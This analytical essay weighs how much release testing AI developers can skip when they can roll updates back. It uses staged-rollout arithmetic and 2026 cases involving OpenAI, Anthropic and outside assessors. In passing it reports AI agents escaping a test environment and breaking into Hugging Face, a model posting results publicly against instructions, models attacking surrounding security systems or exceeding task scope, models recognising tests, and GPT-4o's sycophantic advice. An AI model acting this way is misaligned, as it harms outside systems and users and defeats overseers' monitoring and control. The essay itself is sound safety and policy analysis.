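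A company that finds a dangerous fault can't wait two weeks to remove it. It could instead give notice at the start, by telling everyone in the first stages that they have a trial version and may lose it at any time. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companions, a limited lifespan that users know about from the start.

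A period of overlap, during which people can choose either version, lets them move at their own pace. But it also prolongs the fault. Take an invented group of 100,000 people who are attached to a version that causes one serious harm a day among them. Suppose that withdrawing it overnight would leave 100 of them in crisis, that two weeks' notice would halve that number, and that a six-month overlap would reduce it to 10:

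| How the company withdraws the version | Harm from the fault meanwhile | Harm from the withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After two weeks' notice | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| After a six-month overlap | 180 | 10 | 190 |

If the fault did a tenth as much harm, the long overlap would be the best of the three options, with a total of 28. A long overlap therefore suits mild faults and ordinary retirements, while a severe fault calls for a quick withdrawal, with help for users upset by the change. Gentler withdrawals are less like the fast rollback that the case for looser release tests depends on.

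Keeping an old model available alongside its replacement can cause harm, and the restored GPT-4o may be an example. It remained available for about six months, and the alleged plan to take Bowen Wan off her epilepsy drug dates from that period. Another model might have given similar advice. But if her family's untested claims are true, OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations did not prevent the harm. The people who choose to stay with a flattering model may also be the people most affected by flattery, so a small share of users can account for a large share of the harm.

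Any overlap between the old and new versions also needs a firm end date. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who believed a change was reversible kept trying to fix their companion, while people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after a protest, which may have encouraged people to hope that another protest would work in February.

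Letting users adjust how a model talks could reduce some of the demand for older versions. OpenAI now lets users pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These options could preserve some of what people liked about GPT-4o without its weaknesses, if the warmest settings go through the same sycophancy tests as the default. But they won't satisfy people who see a particular model as a unique individual. One person in Lai's study had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

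Some people need more support than a settings menu can provide. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* says distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be a normal response, and treats it partly as a consumer protection issue. In rare cases, such as a delusional attachment, the withdrawal may be much more dangerous. A company could prepare the replacement model to recognise people distressed by the change and direct them to human help, and test it on such conversations before the switch.

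### Developers who build on a version

Companies that build products on a model can depend on a particular version for more practical reasons. Their engineers have written prompts and software to suit its behavior, and these may stop working after an update. A quick rollback may therefore help chatbot users but cause a second failure for business customers whose engineers have already adapted to the update.

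*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that these customers run their own tests before adopting a new version. In its example, a company requires more than 95% of tests on database code to pass and all structured output to have a valid format. If a new version falls short, someone must review the problem before the company adopts it. In a small trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models, done largely by hand, database and authentication code stayed stable but structured output varied more. For one prompt with missing data, an older model produced the output anyway, while some newer ones returned an empty result, citing security concerns. Some customers might want that caution while others might consider it a failure, so no single test by the provider could meet both needs.

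A customer's gate works only if the customer can stay on the old version in the meantime. Providers make this possible by offering fixed versions, which have a date in their name and don't change. OpenAI's API offered dated versions of GPT-4o alongside chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave developers the updated version used in ChatGPT. A developer who chose the dated version from November 2024 avoided the faults of later updates.

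That developer's users also missed every later improvement. If a newer version gives safer advice about medication, people using an app built on the old one don't benefit, and they may not know which version they are talking to. The provider's rollbacks don't reach them either. Fixed versions therefore protect people from new faults but leave them exposed to known ones until the developer updates the app.

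Fixed versions don't guarantee continuity for everyone either. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu found that OpenAI had published no dated copy of the later GPT-4o, so people who wanted the model they knew from ChatGPT could only get the older version from November 2024.

OpenAI gives organisations more time than individuals to move off a withdrawn model. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, the chatbots they had configured for their own purposes, until 3 April, seven weeks after individuals lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for newer releases, under which these organisations can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. A provider could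 publish the known faults of each older version and reserve the right to end the transition early if one proves severe.

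## Deciding how strict the bar should be for a given update

A company seldom has to choose between testing an update and releasing it untested. It has a list of tests and wants to know which of them it can shorten or drop because it could revert the update later. The answer can differ from one test to the next, so it helps to take each test in turn and ask which faults would get through without it. Four questions about those faults then settle most of the decision:

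1. How soon would the fault show?
2. How many people would have the update by then?
3. What share of the harm could people still repair?
4. Would the company in fact revert?

In the inequality behind the looser bar, exposure depends on how many users have the faulty update and for how long. Repair lowers the harm per user-day. The inequality has no term for willingness to revert, because it assumes that the company reverses the update as soon as it recognises the fault.

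| Question | Answers that allow a looser bar | Answers that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon? | In the first stage, on a measure the company already collects | After everyone has the update, or only through outsiders |
| How many people? | Few enough for the company to contact and help | Most users, or people who never used the product |
| How much repair? | Nearly all, for instance by running a task again | Little, as with a death or a leaked medical history |
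| Would it revert? | Yes, and a named person can order it | Doubtful, because users like the fault or sales depend on the update |

A bad answer on timing or numbers matters more when the potential harm is greater. A company can accept a fault that makes replies slightly too long, even if it takes two months to notice. But if a fault could kill someone, the company should keep any test that would catch it, because even the first stage of the rollout could do irreversible harm. And if the company wouldn't revert the update, good answers to the other questions do little to justify looser tests.

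### A change of formatting

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to use fewer bullet points, and wants to skip a two-week study in which people compare the old and new layouts. Users who dislike the new layout will notice it at once, lose very little, and can ask for a list. The developer also has no strong reason to resist rolling the update back, so it can skip the study and learn from the first stage of the rollout.

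Software that reads the model's output tolerates less variation. In the small trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, some Claude models added explanations when the prompt had asked for code only, one wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A program that expects plain data may fail on the first such reply. The error then appears quickly, but in the customer's logs and not the developer's. If the program handles billing and misreads a reply without failing, the customer may have to trace and refund the incorrect charges.

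This is a reason to keep an automated check of output formats, which takes little time. The check should run each prompt several times, because in the trial the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. The developer should also keep its coding tests, because Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code also looked like a change of presentation but made the tool worse at coding.

### A warmer personality trained on user ratings

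Suppose the developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to make the model warmer, and wants to skip two weeks of tests for flattery and emotional reliance. If the training goes too far, users' ratings may well rise. The milder version of GPT-4o's fault took at least a month to notice, and on a schedule of two one-week stages, everyone would have the update by then. A rollback wouldn't undo decisions people had made on the model's advice, and some of the users most affected would fight to keep the update. All four answers count against skipping the tests, so the developer should run them.

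By measuring flattery directly in the first stage, the developer could probably catch the fault within a week. But a grader that scores live replies for flattery can also score replies to replayed messages, as OpenAI's offline results for GPT-5 showed. The measurement that would make a looser bar safe therefore also makes the release test quick to run, so loosening the bar would save hardly any time.

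### Permission for an agent to act on outside systems

In the last example, an agent that could only read a customer's files gets permission to change them and to send requests to other companies' servers. The developer wants to shorten the tests of whether the agent stays within its assignment.

On timing, this looks like an excellent candidate for a looser bar. OpenAI replayed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face in the original attack. When another model reached the internet during training in September, the monitoring raised an alert and a person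 began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping an agent can also be quick. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes an OpenAI system called Control Room, which blocks all further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, research jobs get no output.

These figures make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. OpenAI built the monitoring after the attack and then tested it on that same attack. Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI uses separate systems to take down models that customers use. The 30-hour window also existed only because the agents had to find a way out and then a way in. An agent with permission to act on outside systems could do damage in its first minute.

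The number of users is a poor guide to the danger from an agent. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the models that attacked Hugging Face, or to the long-running model that posted a result publicly against instructions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Releasing an agent to 1% of users first would therefore offer much less protection than it does for a chatbot. The developer needs to count the systems the agent can reach and assess what it can do to them. The owners of those systems would have to repair any damage, and they may not have backups.

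So the tests should stay here as well, even though the developer would probably notice a fault quickly and be willing to revert. The developer can grant the agent permission in stages, by type of action. The agent could start by proposing changes for a person to approve, then make changes that a backup can undo, and only later send emails or payments.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. In other companies' software, the task stops. The classifiers will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI writes that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment".

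### What a two-week test costs

For less obvious cases, the inequality gives a rough limit. Suppose an update is meant for 500 million users, the stricter test takes 14 days and lowers the chance of shipping a fault by five percentage points, and reverting has no downside. Either way, the company follows the schedule described earlier, releasing the update to 1% of users for a week, 10% for a week and then everyone.

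Skipping the test moves the whole schedule forward by 14 days, which gains 500 million × 14 = 7,000 million user-days of benefit. If the update is worth *v* per user-day and a fault does harm *h* per user-day, skipping the test pays when

**7,000 million × v > 0.05 × h × E**

where *E* is the exposure before the company reverts:

| Day the company reverts | Exposure (user-days) | Skipping the test breaks even when *h* is |
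|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 million | 4,000 times *v* |
| 14 | 385 million | 364 times *v* |
| 21 | 3,885 million | 36 times *v* |
| 30 | 8,385 million | about 17 times *v* |

The top row strongly supports the looser bar. If the company really would catch the fault within a week and reverting would end the harm, the fault would have to harm a user thousands of times as much as the update helps one to justify the stricter bar, and most formatting faults are far less harmful than that.

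The ratios are harder to judge when a fault does nothing to most people but seriously harms a few. Suppose the update is worth a tenth of a cent per user-day, and the fault causes one serious harm per million user-days. If the company reverts on day 7, skipping the test is worth it as long as the company values each serious harm at less than $4 million. If it reverts on day 30, the limit is about $17,000. I doubt many companies would want to publicly defend valuing a psychotic episode that low.

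The assumed reversal cost and benefit matter less than they may seem to. At a tenth of a cent per user-day, a reversal would have to cost $140 million before its cost alone outweighed the two weeks gained. A lower benefit would reduce every dollar limit but leave the ratios unchanged. The length of the test matters more, because if two days were enough to catch the same faults, each limit would fall to a seventh of its value.

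A company might also use the stages instead of a 14-day test followed by a release to everyone at once, but this gains much less time. During those 14 days, the stages deliver only 385 million user-days, or 5.5% of the 7,000 million that an immediate full release would have delivered. After that, everyone has the update either way, so a company that finds the test too slow should find the stages almost as slow.

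The better reason to choose the stages is that they limit exposure, but they do so only for a while. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 2% of tested updates and 7% of untested ones have a fault. Counting days from each release, the expected exposure to a fault is:

| Day the company reverts | Stages, no test (user-days) | Test, then full launch (user-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 million | 70 million |
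| 14 | 27 million | 140 million |
| 21 | 272 million | 210 million |
| 30 | 587 million | 300 million |

If the company catches the fault before about day 18, staged rollout is both faster and safer than the release test. If it catches the fault later, the test is safer. With a reversal on day 30, skipping the test adds 287 million user-days of expected exposure to the fault and gains 385 million user-days of benefit, so skipping it is worthwhile only if the fault's harm per user-day is less than about 1.3 times the update's benefit per user-day. Crashes and broken formats belong in the upper rows of the table, and flattery belongs in the lower ones.

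### Whether the company would keep its promise to revert

All of these figures assume that the company reverts the update on the day it recognises the fault. Suppose instead that it recognises the fault on day 7, but there is a 10% chance that it argues about what to do until day 30. The average exposure rises from 35 million to 870 million user-days, and the break-even harm falls from 4,000 times the benefit to about 160 times. Even a 1% chance lowers the break-even harm to about 1,200 times the benefit. A small chance of delay can therefore cancel most of the advantage of fast detection.

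There is some financial reason to doubt that a company would withdraw a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. If OpenAI withdrew such a model, it would lose income immediately, while much of the harm it avoided would have fallen on other people. Customers who relied on the model for their defences would also object, some with good reason.

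Rivals add to the pressure. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This is evidence that OpenAI will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety, but the pause applied to training and evaluation, and no customer lost a product they were using.

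The long-running model that OpenAI took away from its own staff is a slightly closer case, since people were already using it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it a good sign that the company had taken down a "well loved system" at the expense of its own progress. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the decision but finds it worrying that it counts as good news. He also warns against using each incident only to patch the latest symptom, which a company could still do after a rollback. Paying users, unlike employees, can cancel their subscriptions, and when OpenAI took GPT-4o away from them in August 2025, it gave the model back within days.

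Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes decides the matter. Outside pressure seems to have decided the largest withdrawal of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that Anthropic suspended all access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a government directive. The suspension shows that a company can withdraw its leading models from everyone, but it is little evidence of whether a company would do so by choice.

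Unclear authority can delay a reversal even when nobody opposes it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, is fairly clear about who decides on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. A chatbot that has become too agreeable doesn't obviously fall under that policy. For such faults, the company should name someone before launch who can order a rollback at any time and whose bonus doesn't depend on how many people use the product.

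A company can make its promise to revert an update more believable by keeping the old version loaded on enough servers and practising the switch, which shows that it is able to revert. To show that it is also willing, it needs to have reverted updates that users liked, and very few such cases are publicly known so far.

### Stop rules and outside assessors

A company can bind itself by setting the conditions for a halt in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines of this kind for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include thresholds that block further work if a model recognises too many tests, and alerts that can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI stated that the guidelines don't cover deployment, so they don't specify what would halt a rollout.

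annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests fixing the length of the test as well. A developer would file a short fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, and could use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to surface. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for instance a patched model needed to counter one that was already doing damage.

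The proposal covers only internal use of models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors, so most routine updates would be exempt. But it addresses a real weakness of the inequality, which is that a team that wants to launch can always find reasons to value the lost days more highly. A fixed period removes that argument. The emergency exception also partly answers the objection that delay causes deaths. However, a fixed wait achieves nothing if the developer has no good test to run during it.

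Stop rules also catch only the problems someone thought to measure. A stop rule for the April 2025 update would probably not have covered sycophancy. An outside assessor might have pointed out the gap, but one who reports after six weeks can't halt a rollout that finishes in two weeks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will work inside the company. Mowshowitz describes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review the alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a further review of about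 eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions.

That further review matters most for how strict the bar is in practice. Mowshowitz complains that none of the four current assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, nobody outside the company will know whether it kept to a stop rule or quietly changed it.

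Assessors have become more independent in some ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which payment never depended on the results, but assessors needed OpenAI's approval before they published. Apollo says that OpenAI may now ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

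Access is a bigger problem. Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of a report by the US broadcaster NPR. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Her objection matters in practice for release decisions because in April 2025 OpenAI's testers reportedly discussed sycophancy in a Slack channel, while the formal results did not include it.

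Stop rules and assessors would work better together. Before the first stage, a company could file its stop rule with an assessor, along with the stage dates and the name of the person who can order a halt. Afterwards, the assessor would report whether the company had followed the rule, which would make any violation visible. This would require far less access than studying the model's behavior.

### What developers did in 2026

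In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, reportedly about 20 organisations, according to IBM. It had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses, and had used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. The limited release came on top of these tests, and Engadget reports that the US government had asked for it. OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

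IBM engineer Chris Hay took the opposite view on the company's podcast, arguing that it is best to put everything "out in the wild", let everybody discover the true problems and then fix them. That works well for faults that users recognise and report, but badly for a model that can help attackers, because attackers have no reason to report what they find.

GPT-6 Astra had to meet a stricter bar. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had those abilities but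 its safeguards were sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tempted both models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI began the staged rollout only after that. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Limiting who can use a dangerous function makes sense however quickly the rest of the rollout goes. But because the first stage was only a few days long, OpenAI was relying mostly on its tests to find faults that take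 longer to appear. Transformer doubts how much those tests showed, because Astra is unusually aware of being tested and harder to monitor than earlier models.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative case. OpenAI already had vetted partners, monitors that could stop an agent, and a recent staged release to copy, so it could have offered the new model to the same partners and watched what happened. Instead it withheld the model after poor results in alignment tests, because the model failed to stay within the scope of tasks, according to an ITPro headline. For that fault at least, OpenAI didn't accept a staged release as a substitute for passing the test. The decision was easier because customers could keep using Astra and lost only the improvement.

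In OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, a model has to meet further requirements as it reaches more people. OpenAI lists isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. IT之家 reports that the company also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI accepts that these slow its releases. This approach differs from setting fewer requirements at the start because the company could revert later. However, this is OpenAI's own description, and outsiders have yet to check it against a particular release.

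All of these were new frontier models, which are harder cases than routine updates. They may have abilities that nobody has thought to test, old conversations are a poor guide to how people will use them, and the worst fault could lead to a major cyberattack. A developer can reasonably hold back such a model and still release a small change to a chatbot's layout after an afternoon of automated checks.

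OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is a better guide to routine practice. OpenAI reused the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 but still ran safety evaluations on the updated models, including tests of disallowed content and mental health. It ran these at the lowest reasoning settings because that is how most people use the models. It also included tests designed for users under 18 for the first time.
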